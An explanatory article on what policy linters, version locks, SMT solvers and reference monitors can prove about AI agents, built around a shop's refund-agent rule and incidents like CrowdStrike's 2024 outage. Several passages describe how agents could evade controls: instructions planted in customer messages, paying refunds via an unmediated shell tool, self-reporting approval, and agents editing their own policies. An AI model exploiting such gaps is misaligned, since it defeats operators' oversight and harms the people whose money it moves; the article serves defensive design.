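# What formal checks can prove about autonomous software: policy linters, version locks and verified invariants

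## What is being checked: the rule, the version or the behaviour?

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An old example is a program that trades shares based on price signals. A newer kind is the agent, in which a language model chooses the actions. For example, a customer-service agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and refunds the customer. A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as issue a refund or write a file.

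People who run autonomous software want some assurance about what it will not do, and machine-checked rules are one way to get it. Demand for such checks grew in 2026 as agents moved into work where mistakes have serious consequences. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with five partner agencies and described agentic AI as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments" (CISA, 2026).

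A policy is a machine-readable set of rules about which actions the software may take. "Deny every payment to an account opened today", written in a form a computer can apply, is a policy with one rule. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, found that practitioners also use the word for privacy laws, tone-of-voice guidelines, database permissions and, in reinforcement learning, the trained model itself. She reserves it for requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them, which excludes a law until people have broken it down into such requirements.

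### A refund rule, written down exactly

For example, a shop might run an agent with two tools. The tool approve(order) sends an order to a manager and records any approval. The tool refund(order, amount) pays money back to the customer. The shop's one rule is that a refund above 500 euros needs a manager's approval recorded earlier in the session.

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of a system. The trace "approve(A17), refund(A17, 800)" obeys the rule if the manager agreed, but the same two calls in the opposite order break it. So you can't tell from the call refund(A17, 800) alone whether it is acceptable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a similar rule among its motivating cases, which permits a request only if the session's history contains the required approval.

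Proving anything about the rule takes a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system that a theorem can be about. A small one will do for the shop. The state is a pair (A, R), where A is the set of orders with an approval so far in the session and R is the set of refunds paid so far, each an order with an amount. Both start empty. A successful approve(o) adds o to A, and refund(o, x) adds (o, x) to R. The rule then becomes an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach:

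*for every (o, x) in R, if x > 500 then o is in A.*

Because the condition must hold in every state, it can require the approval to come before the refund, even though it describes only single states. If the refund comes first, the final state satisfies the condition, since A17 has its approval by then, but the state between the two calls does not.

The line above is also a specification, the precise statement that a proof has to establish, and it has consequences the shop may not have considered. It allows two refunds of 400 euros on the same order without involving a manager, and it lets one approval cover any number of refunds of any amount. The English sentence leaves both cases open to interpretation, but the formal version permits them, which is quite possibly not what the shop wants.

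### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that the refund agent "passed its checks" could mean any of these:

1. The policy text is well formed.
2. The policy forbids large unapproved refunds for every request it can describe.
3. The files now running are the files that someone reviewed.
4. The system never pays a large refund without approval.

The shop cares about the last one. Different tools establish the other three, and none of the three implies it.

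A linter is a program that checks a text (code, configuration or policy) for faults without running it. If someone typed "ammount" where the refund tool has a field "amount", a linter with a list of the tool's fields can flag the line. It would not flag 5000 typed in place of the rule's 500, because the policy is still well formed, even though it now allows the agent to pay out 900 euros without a manager's approval.

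A solver would catch the typo. Solvers are programs that decide whether any input can satisfy a logical formula and give an example if one can. An engineer asks the solver to find a request with an amount above 500 euros, no approval on record and the verdict "allow". If the policy contains the typo, the solver returns a counterexample, an input that breaks the claimed property, such as a refund of 501 euros. Once the typo is fixed, the solver reports that no such request exists. That result covers every order and every amount, which no list of test cases could.

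This result covers only the policy, not everything the agent does. If the agent can also run shell commands and read a file containing the payment service's password, it can pay the refund from the command line without sending a request to the policy. If each request has an "approved: yes/no" field that the agent fills in itself, the policy can give the correct verdict on a false description. The policy may also be well written but not connected to the payment tool.

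A version lock is a record that fixes exact versions of files and rejects anything else. It usually identifies each version by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that in practice changes if even one character does. A lock containing the hash of the reviewed refund policy rejects a copy in which someone has since added a 5000. If the reviewer overlooked a 5000 that was already there, the lock preserves the mistake. An agent's behaviour also depends on things no reviewed file contains, such as tomorrow's email from a customer.

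The first three claims together do not establish the last, which covers every trace the real system can produce. A shop can have a well-formed policy, a solver's proof about it and a lock on every file, while the reviewed, locked configuration still includes the shell tool. Conversely, an agent with no policy may never pay a large unapproved refund because no customer asks for one. Facts about texts and fingerprints bear on the system's behaviour only if something connects the texts to the actions.

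Could the shop simply watch the agent for a while, or hire people to attack it? Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, considered this in connection with "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into the shared computers of the day. Repairing the flaws a team finds gives no assurance that the team found them all. If a team finds nothing, all anyone can conclude is that the security of the system is unknown. (No team that Anderson knew of had failed to get in.)

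### The same verdict every time

Engineers often recommend these checks because they are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same verdict. For the refund rule, the input is the call together with the record of approvals, so refund(A17, 800) can get "deny" at 10:00 and "allow" at 10:05 if an approval is recorded in between. Determinism lets an auditor replay a disputed decision and prevents an attacker from getting a request through by chance after repeated attempts.

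It does not make the verdict right. The policy with the 5000 in it is exactly as deterministic as the correct one.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put small deterministic checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools of a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Each gate compared a proposed database change with one rule and either allowed or rejected it. To audit the gates, they checked whether the benchmark's reference solution made the calls that a gate had blocked. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, and the reference solution made none of them. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, and the reference solution made 40 of them. Both gates were reproducible, but about 95% of the baggage gate's blocks were wrong. Determinism also doesn't settle what should happen when a gate itself crashes. In this design the call went ahead, which avoids new false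 blocks but lets some calls through unchecked.

### A sentence in the instructions, or a monitor outside the agent

The easiest place to put the refund rule ("Never refund more than 500 euros without a manager's approval") is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the language model reads along with each conversation. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The model may well comply most of the time, but compliance isn't guaranteed, because its output is partly random, it makes errors under ordinary conditions, and a sentence planted in a customer's message can lead it to break the rule.

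When the model makes a mistake, the tool often doesn't stop it. Reddy and colleagues call a tool policy-permissive if it runs any well-formed call, even one whose result the rules forbid. If the shop's refund tool is policy-permissive, it pays out on refund(A17, 800) because the call names a real order and a valid amount. The tool returns no error, the agent reports the job done, and an operator reading the transcript sees nothing wrong.

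The other place is a monitor, a component outside the agent that receives each action before it takes effect and can block it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Applied to the shop, the cycle starts when the agent proposes refund(A17, 800). The monitor holds the call, works out the state that would follow, with (A17, 800) added to R, and tests that state against the invariant. If A17 is not in A, the monitor discards the projected state, blocks the call and returns a reason, so that the agent can ask a manager. If A17 is in A, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one.

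The check gives the same verdict whatever the agent's reasons, whether it misread the rule, believed a lying customer or followed a planted instruction. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes the resulting guarantee as a set of permitted actions that holds whatever the language model does. In its tests with two small open models behind the same monitor, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded with one model and 12 of 156 with the other. All of them belonged to a single task in which the attack falsified content while staying within the policy. A comparable attack on the shop would persuade its agent to refund 400 euros for a parcel that had arrived. The monitor determined which attacks could succeed, but their success rate depended on the model.

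The sentence in the prompt is still useful. Baracaldo does not object to it as guidance, and an agent that has read the rule can ask the manager first and avoid a blocked call. Some rules, such as "Do not flatter the customer", have no exact version to put in a monitor. For those, a softer mechanism, perhaps a second language model acting as judge, may be the best available. Even among exact rules, blocking works only for safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at an identifiable point in a trace and cannot be undone by what follows. The refund rule is exact and is a safety property, so leaving it to the prompt alone gives up a guarantee that a monitor could provide.

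### What a monitor has to be

The idea of a monitor is much older than agents. In 1972 the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program he liked. An agent with real tools and unpredictable output poses much the same problem. Anderson proposed that a "reference monitor" check every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do, and set three requirements for the mechanism.

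The security mechanism must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could change it and then do as they like. It must always be invoked, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the mechanism and must meet the same standards. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equated "small enough" with "capable of being proved to be correct".

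His example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either. Its roughly 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had broken in repeatedly, so it was not tamper-proof.

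A rule in a system prompt is no better. No separate mechanism checks each action before it happens, text that arrives during the session can override the rule, and an entire language model applies it.

Real monitors have most trouble meeting the "always invoked" requirement. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which adds a monitor to common agent frameworks, leaves engineers to ensure that every effect passes through the monitor, and does not claim to prove that it does. A linter can help by finding code that calls a tool directly, but it misses calls whose target is chosen at run time and anything inside third-party libraries. A stronger measure is to block the tools' processes from the network except for a route to the monitor. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that routes agents' tool calls through a gateway, withdraws its earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated". A recount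 found 59 paths from agent to system, 43 of them mediated.

Anderson also saw that proving the formal model secure was only part of certifying a system. Certifiers then had to show separately that the built system matched the model. He also listed the assumptions behind his principles: correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the refund monitor, it includes the database of approvals and the login that distinguishes managers from everyone else. *Agenra* (2026) is a policy language for agents with a formally verified core, but its proofs do not cover the code that translates policies, the transport of messages or the link that passes permitted calls to the tools. Its theorems also assume one call at a time. A compromised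 address directory can return a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. If the shop never wrote a rule about splitting an 800-euro refund in two, both halves go through.

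## What does a policy linter establish?

A monitor enforces whatever policy file it loads, typos included. A linter inspects the file before that happens. To see what it can find, take the shop's refund rule in the file format of the Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source tools for controlling agents that Microsoft (2026) launched in April. In the format that Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* describes, the rule could look like this:

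```
version: "1.0"
name: refund-policy
rules:
  - name: approved-refunds
    condition: {field: approved, operator: eq, value: true}
    action: allow
    priority: 100
  - name: large-refunds
    condition: {field: amount, operator: gt, value: 500}
    action: deny
    priority: 90
defaults:
  action: allow
```

The operator "eq" means "equals" and "gt" means "greater than". The engine tries the rules in order, from the highest priority number to the lowest, and acts on the first one that matches. It therefore allows an approved refund of any size, denies an unapproved refund above 500 euros and allows everything else by default. The value of "approved" comes from the shop's records.

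### Reading the file, step by step

A linter first parses the file, turning its characters into a tree of keys and values. A missing bracket usually makes parsing fail, and the linter reports the line. A wrong indent sometimes still produces a valid tree, but with a key attached to the wrong parent.

Next the linter compares the tree with a schema, which lists the keys each part of the file must have and may have. If someone deletes "value: 500", the schema check catches that the large-refunds rule has no limit to compare the amount with. If the schema allows keys it doesn't list, a misspelt key such as "defualts" gets through and the shop's default silently disappears. The policy checker for OpenClaw, another agent system, is stricter. According to OpenClaw's *政策* ("Policy"), an unsupported key makes the check fail.

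Third, the linter checks types. The limit is a number if written as 500 but text if written as "500". PolicyLayer's *What is Policy Linting?*, a vendor's explainer, gives putting a number in quotation marks as a typical fault, because a numeric comparison with text is always false. The large-refunds rule would then never match, and the default would let every refund through.

The linter then resolves names, checking that each name in the policy refers to something that exists. This step catches "ammount" if the linter has a list of the refund tool's fields.

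Last, the linter checks for patterns that have caused trouble before. Typical ones are a wildcard that grants access to every tool, a temporary permission with no expiry date, and a rule that can never apply because an earlier rule has the same condition. The shop's default, "allow everything else", might also trigger a warning. It is harmless with two tools, but if someone later adds a shell tool, the policy will already permit it.

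Some of these patterns are rules an organization sets for itself. Securight's *Agent Policy Linter*, another vendor's page, shows sample output that includes an error for a tool that can delete data but has no rule for escalating to a human, and a warning for a policy last reviewed 178 days ago. A shop could likewise require a limit for every tool that pays out money, which would catch a policy that lacked the large-refunds rule entirely.

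Suppose the author typed "lt" (less than) instead of "gt". The policy then denies unapproved refunds below 500 euros and allows those above. The linter still passes the file, because it parses and matches the schema, 500 is a number, "amount" exists, and "lt" is a valid operator, which the tutorial uses to deny requests with a low confidence score. Someone would notice this mistake quickly, since customers owed 20 euros would start to complain, whereas the 5000 typo might go unnoticed for months.

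A linter can at most compare a policy file with what somebody earlier decided policies of this kind should contain. Securight claims that its linter validates "both structure and intent", but the file doesn't contain the shop's intent.

### Misses and false alarms

A check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty file that passes, and a false alarm is a good file that the check rejects. A check is sound for a property if it has no misses, meaning that every file that passes has the property. It is complete if it has no false alarms, meaning that every file with the property passes. (Some writers on bug-finding tools swap the two terms.) Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a linter that rejects every file is sound and one that accepts every file is complete.

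The search for conflicting rules shows the trade-off. A simple linter warns when an allow rule and a deny rule have the same condition. It misses a conflict between "amount greater than 500" and "amount at least 500.01" because the wording differs, even though both conditions cover the same refunds. A stricter linter could warn whenever some request matches both an allow rule and a deny rule. But it would also flag the shop's policy, where an approved refund of 800 euros matches both rules. The shop intends this overlap and uses priorities to determine which rule applies.

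Better engineering can remove both kinds of error for a file this small, but not for general programs. Many linters inspect ordinary code, and the shop might want one to check whether its agent's code can ever pay a large refund without approval. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect check. It concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

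No linter can always tell whether a program will ever pay a refund above 500 euros. For any program P that has nothing to do with refunds, we could write a second program that runs P and then pays a refund of 800 euros. The second program pays that refund if and only if P finishes, so a linter that could always predict the refund could also tell whether any given P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

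A linter that checks the behaviour of general programs must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes return "don't know", and its designers choose which. The theorem doesn't apply to the refund policy, because the engine makes at most two comparisons per request and then stops. That limit allows a solver to answer questions about the policy exactly, which is one reason to keep loops out of policy languages.

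The theorem also doesn't limit checks on text. *Shift-Left Governance for AI Agents* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a check that blocks code which imports certain cryptographic libraries outside approved modules. Such a check can determine exactly whether a file contains the line "import hashlib", but not whether the code does cryptography badly. It would block a program that uses hashlib to find duplicate photos, and it would pass one that gets its cryptography from a library missing from the list.

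### Microsoft's policy linter

The toolkit has a command called lint-policy, which its developers added in March 2026. The developer imran-siddique (2026), in *feat: add governance policy linter CLI command*, lists what it checks. These faults count as errors:

- invalid YAML (the file format), or a file that isn't a set of keys and values
- a missing version, name or list of rules
- an unknown operator or action
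- a priority that isn't a whole number

The linter gives only a warning for an empty list of rules, an outdated key name, or an allow rule and a deny rule with the same condition. The command reports failure only for errors, unless the user turns on strict mode. A policy therefore passes in normal mode even if it has no rules and allows everything by default.

The list includes no check on field names, so a rule about "ammount" passes too. Such a check would be hard to add because a policy file doesn't declare which fields exist. The calling program supplies them to the engine at run time. In the tutorial, the component that connects the engine to Microsoft's own agent framework supplies five: the agent, the message, a timestamp, a streaming flag and a message count. Even a correctly spelt rule about "amount" would have no value to test unless the shop wrote code to supply one. The tutorial's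 sample policy for production tests four fields, and none of them is among the five.

A linter's result also covers only the files it checks. The toolkit can validate policies automatically at each commit, which mosiddi justifies with the example of a typo that silently disables every deny rule. The commit hook runs only on YAML and JSON files with "polic" in the name, but the engine loads every YAML file in whatever directory it is given. If the shop keeps its policy in rules/refunds.yaml, the engine enforces a file that the hook skipped. Developers can also bypass checks that run on their own machines, so the toolkit repeats policy validation on the server.

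Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit as a whole does not correlate sequences of actions that are each allowed but harmful together, such as the shop's split refund.

### Linting instructions written in English

Many agents also read instruction files written in ordinary language, such as CLAUDE.md or SKILL.md, and there are linters for these too. The open-source linter *agnix* has 230 rules for the files of several coding agents. Its stated purpose is to catch broken configurations before the agents silently ignore them.

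A policy linter is useful because it can detect with certainty that an instruction file is in the wrong folder or has a malformed header, either of which may keep the file from reaching the language model. It can also find references to files that no longer exist. It cannot check whether an instruction is the intended one. "Never refund less than 500 euros without a manager's approval" would pass, just as the correct version with "more than" would. A second language model could usefully flag the sentence as odd, but its answer would not be proof and might differ on the next run. Passing the linter also doesn't show that the agent will follow the file.

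### CrowdStrike: 21 fields checked, 20 supplied

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks, and Windows computers around the world crashed and kept restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* reports Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected machines and serious disruption at hospitals and airlines. The update was a data file of matching rules, not program code, and a validator had passed it.

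CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a rule that passed validation crashed customers' computers. The Falcon sensor installed on each computer contains an interpreter that compares the matching rules with values describing what the computer is doing. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for rules of this type, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The validator checked new rules against the definitions file, so it accepted a rule that used the 21st field. When the interpreter on customers' machines tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed. Because the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, this crashed Windows too.

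The mismatch had been there since February. Twelve automated test cases, a stress test and several live updates failed to expose it because every rule in them had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the value. One of the two rules sent out on 19 July was the first to require a specific value in that field.

So the validator established that the new rules agreed with the definitions, and CrowdStrike's engineers assumed that the sensor did too. The company calls the validator's fault a "logic error", which is a slightly odd label, since the comparison was right and the definitions misdescribed the sensor. Comparing the two numbers when building the sensor would have caught the mismatch, and CrowdStrike put that check into production eight days after the outage. Testing with a specific value in each field would also have caught it, and so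 would running the new rules in a real interpreter before release. CrowdStrike also introduced staged releases, which wouldn't have revealed the cause but would have limited the crashes to far fewer computers.

A refund policy that depends on "amount" has the same fault if it is connected to a component that never supplies an amount, but here the fault may not cause a crash. If the engine treats a missing field as "no match", it applies the default, which is to pay the refund.

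### Google Cloud: a policy with blank fields

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with policy data. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer that had checkout and payment problems that day, reposted Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The program that failed, Service Control, helps decide whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota.

On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks and released it region by region. No region had trouble, but the release didn't test the new code, which only ran when a certain kind of policy was present, and none was. Two weeks later someone added such a policy with fields unintentionally left blank, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the missing values, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted in every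 region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within forty, though one large region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover fully.

Here Google had checked the program by releasing it gradually, on the assumption that an uneventful release meant the code worked. The report describes no validation of the policy data itself. A schema requiring those fields to be filled, one of the simplest checks a linter performs, would have stopped the policy before it spread. A test with one blank field would have exposed the fault in the code, and a code linter might have done so too. Microsoft's toolkit, for instance, sets the compiler for its .NET version to warn about every possible use of a missing value and to treat warnings in shipped packages as errors. Google promised better static analysis and testing, and said that globally copied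 data would spread in stages.

Google also decided that Service Control should "fail open", letting requests through when a check fails, as the simulated airline's gates did. That makes sense for quotas, where serving a few customers too much is better than serving nobody. A refund monitor with the same setting would pay out every large refund while it was broken. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, describes Microsoft's engine as denying a request whenever its evaluation produces an error. With that setting, a blank field in the shop's policy could stop all refunds until someone fixed the file.

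## What can a solver prove about a set of rules?

A linter misses the 5000 typed in place of 500. To catch it, a check has to work out which refunds the policy allows. A solver can do this for every possible refund at once if the policy language is simple enough to translate into logic.

Amazon designed Cedar, its open-source language for authorization (deciding who may do what), with that translation in mind. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now applies Cedar to agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) describes a gateway that intercepts every tool call an agent makes, and a converter that turns a team's ordinary-language rules into Cedar. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* gives an example close to the shop's rule, in which an agent may refund up to 100 dollars and must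 pass anything larger to a human.

### The refund rule in Cedar

*AutoCedar* (2026) uses Cedar's analysis tools to check policies that a language model writes. It defines a request as a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context (further facts). In the shop, the principal is the agent, the action is a refund and the resource is the order. The context holds the refund amount and whether a manager has approved it.

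Cedar has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise, including when no rule matches. The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in Microsoft's engine, which stops at the first match.

Suppose the shop starts with the first two rules below, and a colleague adds the third some months later:

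```
// 1. small refunds
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

// 2. approved refunds
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.approved };

// 3. premium customers
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.premium };
```

Amounts are in whole euros, and "premium" is a field in the shop's record of the order. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and a linter would not flag any of them.

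### Turning the rules into a formula

Let *a* be the amount, *p* the statement that a manager has approved the refund, and *m* the statement that the order belongs to a premium customer. The three rules together permit a refund exactly when

*a ≤ 500 or p or m.*

The shop wants to know whether this ever permits an unapproved refund above 500 euros. That amounts to looking for values that make the following formula true:

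*(a ≤ 500 or p or m) and a > 500 and not p.*

A whole number in Cedar has about 18 quintillion possible values, too many to try one by one, so policy tools use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. An SMT solver combines a search over true and false values with specialized procedures for subjects such as arithmetic.

Here the last two parts of the formula have to hold, so "a > 500" is true and *p* is false. That leaves two ways to make the bracket true. If the solver tries "a ≤ 500", its arithmetic procedure reports that no number is both at most 500 and above 500, which disposes of every such amount in one step. The solver then tries *m* and finds no clash. The arithmetic procedure supplies a number above 500, and the solver returns a counterexample:

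```
amount = 501, approved = false, premium = true
```

So the third rule lets the agent pay premium customers any amount without a manager. If the shop asks the same question about the first two rules alone, *m* disappears from the formula. The solver then rules out every possibility and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true. This result is a proof, and for a formula this short you can check it by hand.

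The proof covers every set of records the shop might hold, as well as every amount. *Cedar* (2024) describes the symbolic compiler, which translates policies into formulas and represents stored records as unknown functions. The solver can choose any values for these functions, so a counterexample can involve a premium customer even if the shop has none yet. It can also involve a combination that another program in the shop rules out, and an engineer then has to recognize it as harmless.

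A solver checks only the properties it is given. The first rule also permits a refund of −800 euros, because −800 is at most 500. Depending on the payment service, this might charge the customer. The proof about large refunds is still correct, but someone has to check for negative refunds separately.

### Forbid rules, and what happens when one fails

The shop could close the hole by deleting the third rule. It could also add a fourth:

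```
// 4. no large refund without approval
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 && !context.approved };
```

(The symbol && means "and", and ! means "not".) The solver can now prove the property again, and the proof holds no matter what permit rules anyone adds later, because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule.

But the third rule no longer has any effect. A premium customer can get a refund only if it is small or approved, and the first two rules already permit those. A solver can show this by proving that the policy permits the same requests with and without the third rule. It can't determine whether premium customers should get large refunds without a manager's approval, so the two people in the shop who disagree about this will have to discuss it.

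Forbid rules also have a weakness, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error when evaluated. Ignoring a permit rule can cause Cedar to deny a request it should allow, but ignoring a forbid rule can cause it to allow a request it should deny. Suppose the program that builds the requests leaves out the field "approved", and the agent proposes to refund 800 euros to a premium customer. Rules 2 and 4 produce errors, so Cedar ignores them and allows the refund under rule 3.

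Cedar guards against this with a validator, which checks the policy against a schema of the fields in each kind of request. The symbolic compiler relies on the validator's guarantees, and "every request" in its proofs means every request that fits the schema. The shop therefore also needs to reject requests that don't fit. CrowdStrike also had a definitions file, but its sensor supplied one field fewer than the file listed.

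### Is the new policy the same, or stricter?

A solver can check whether a rewritten policy is equivalent to the original, meaning that both permit exactly the same requests. It searches for a request and a set of stored records for which one policy allows the request and the other denies it. If no such combination exists, the policies are equivalent, even if their wording differs.

In August 2026 Google released a verifier that can do this for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of a rule that admits traffic on two network ports, 80 and 443, but only in production. An agent tidies it up:

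```
before:  (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
after:   is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

The symbol || means "or", and CEL applies "and" before "or", so "is_prod" restricts only port 80 in the new version. The verifier returns port 443 outside production as a counterexample, because the new rule evaluates to true there and the old one evaluated to false. A test suite that covered only production would have passed both versions. Google offers the tool mainly because an agent that writes policies can fit them to the existing tests and still get other inputs wrong.

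Often a change is fine as long as it goes in one direction. To check whether a new policy is at least as strict as the old one, the solver looks for a request that the new policy permits and the old one denies. Searching in both directions gives one of four answers: the policies are equivalent, the new one is stricter, the new one is looser, or each permits something the other denies. The solver would classify the 5000 typo as "looser".

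*AutoCedar* builds on the fact that people can also write many requirements as Cedar policies. The shop could keep a short policy with only rules 1 and 2 as a ceiling, and accept a new version only if it permits nothing the ceiling doesn't. Nobody would have to write a logical question for each change. Someone still has to get the ceiling right, though, and a mistaken 5000 there would be worse than one in the policy.

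### Proofs that hold because nothing matches

A policy that denies every refund also stays below the ceiling, as does one whose permit rules can never match, for instance because someone typed "amount > 500 && amount < 50". In both cases the solver correctly reports that the policy permits no large unapproved refund, but the agent cannot issue any refunds at all.

The remedy is to check whether the policy permits any refund at all, which Cedar's compiler can also do. The shop could also add a floor to its ceiling, a policy listing the refunds that must always go through, such as those up to 500 euros. Any acceptable policy must then permit at least the refunds in the floor and at most those in the ceiling.

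Google's verifier lets engineers state a requirement as an assumption and an assertion, then tries to prove that the assertion holds whenever the assumption does. In Google's example, a policy controls which programs may run on a company's machines. The assumption is that the requester is not an administrator and has no approval, and the assertion is that the policy's answer is "false". The verifier finds a violation because the policy's first condition admits any program that has special privileges and runs in production, without checking whether the requester is an administrator or has approval. The counterexample is a request to run a privileged program in production, made without approval by someone who belongs to no groups.

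Contradictory assumptions can make a proof meaningless, just as rules that never match can. In this policy, an administrator is anyone in the group "admin". If an engineer assumed that the requester is an administrator and belongs to no groups, no request would satisfy both conditions, so any assertion would hold, including both "every request gets in" and "no request gets in".

Sometimes the thing that nobody covered is a range of inputs. An engineer writes a condition that is supposed to hold for every request:

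```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The engineer thought of low ports and high ports but forgot the ones in between. Google's verifier returns port 81 as its counterexample. All 944 ports from 81 to 1024 are uncovered, but a counterexample is a single input, so someone who tries to fix the rule by changing 80 to 81 will get 82 next time. The gap includes port 443, which websites use for encrypted traffic. If a policy has one rule for low ports and another for high ones, its default determines what happens to port 443. Cedar would deny the request, whereas the shop's file for Microsoft's engine would allow it because its default is "allow".

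### Why the solver can finish the job

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect check of what general programs do. The theorem does not apply to Cedar because Cedar is not a general programming language. It has no loops, and its rules cannot call arbitrary code. Evaluating a rule always takes a limited number of comparisons and lookups, so the compiler can write out everything the rule might do as a finite formula.

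*Cedar* reports that the resulting encoding is decidable, sound and complete, and calls this the first such result for a non-trivial policy language. In linter terms, the solver has no misses and no false alarms, and it always reaches an answer, though that can take a very long time. This relies on a limited language that can't express some rules. A Cedar request contains no history, so the policy cannot add up split refunds or check whether an approval came earlier in the session. Another program has to track that history and fill in "approved" correctly.

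Google's verifier, by contrast, returns "Inconclusive" when a possible violation depends on a function whose behavior it can't determine. This can happen when a program that uses CEL adds its own functions. Google claims that every violation the tool reports is therefore real and reproducible. The tool also limits how deeply it explores nested structures such as lists within lists. In general, a search with such a limit proves nothing about inputs beyond it.

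Omitting loops is not enough if the permissions can change. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed this in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described the permissions on a computer as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they can act on, and rights such as "read" or "own" in the cells. Commands change the table. For example, if Anna owns a file, a command can give Ben the right to read it. Commands can also create users and files, which adds rows and columns.

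The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it. Each single command is trivial to check, but the three proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every set of commands. Their proof uses the table as the memory of a simulated computer. Rights stand for the symbols in memory, commands carry out the steps of the computation, and the right leaks into the cell if and only if the computation finishes. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore determine whether any computation finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

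The result concerns a method that would work for all systems, so a particular system may still be easy to analyze. For instance, if commands can't create anything new, the table has only finitely many possible states, and a program can in principle search them all. Cedar avoids the difficulty by analyzing one request under rules that stay fixed.

The problem returns when agents edit the rules, and Google already describes agents that draft and deploy policies by themselves. A series of edits that each look harmless might end with the agent permitted to pay any refund. The fixed ceiling prevents this if a check outside the agent's control rejects every version that permits anything beyond it, and nobody has to predict which edits the agent will make. The agent must also be unable to edit the ceiling or mark its own refunds as approved.

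### From storage buckets to business rules

AWS used solvers on policies long before it sold agents. Its tool Zelkova, which John Backes and colleagues described in 2018, translates AWS customers' access policies into formulas and compares them, much as Cedar's compiler does. In 2022 Neha Rungta of AWS published a paper on this work titled *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, a reference to its volume. In 2025 AWS published Cedar Analysis, open-source tools that include the symbolic compiler and a command-line program for comparing policies.

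Most customers never see a formula and instead use products such as IAM Access Analyzer, which reports who can reach which resources in an account, and S3 Block Public Access, which checks whether a storage bucket (a folder in Amazon's cloud) is open to the internet. Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* traces IAM Access Analyzer to the Automated Reasoning Group that Byron Cook founded at AWS more than a decade ago.

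This record is good evidence that solvers can check real policies in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the specification was unusually easy to write. "Can a stranger on the internet read this bucket?" means the same thing for nearly every customer, so Amazon's experts could write the question once and run it for everybody. Refund rules differ too much between shops for that. One shop might require a manager to approve anything above 500 euros, another might exempt premium customers, and another might not have settled on a rule yet.

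### AWS Greenlight

AWS is now trying to do for business rules what it did for buckets. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026 it presented Greenlight, a service in preview that checks agents' tool calls against a company's own policies. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how a team uses it:

1. Greenlight denies the agent all tools and network destinations, and the team decides which connections to open.
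2. The team selects documents such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from them.
3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and accepts or rejects it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved policies to a monitor, either the AgentCore gateway or an open-source sandbox called Strands Box.

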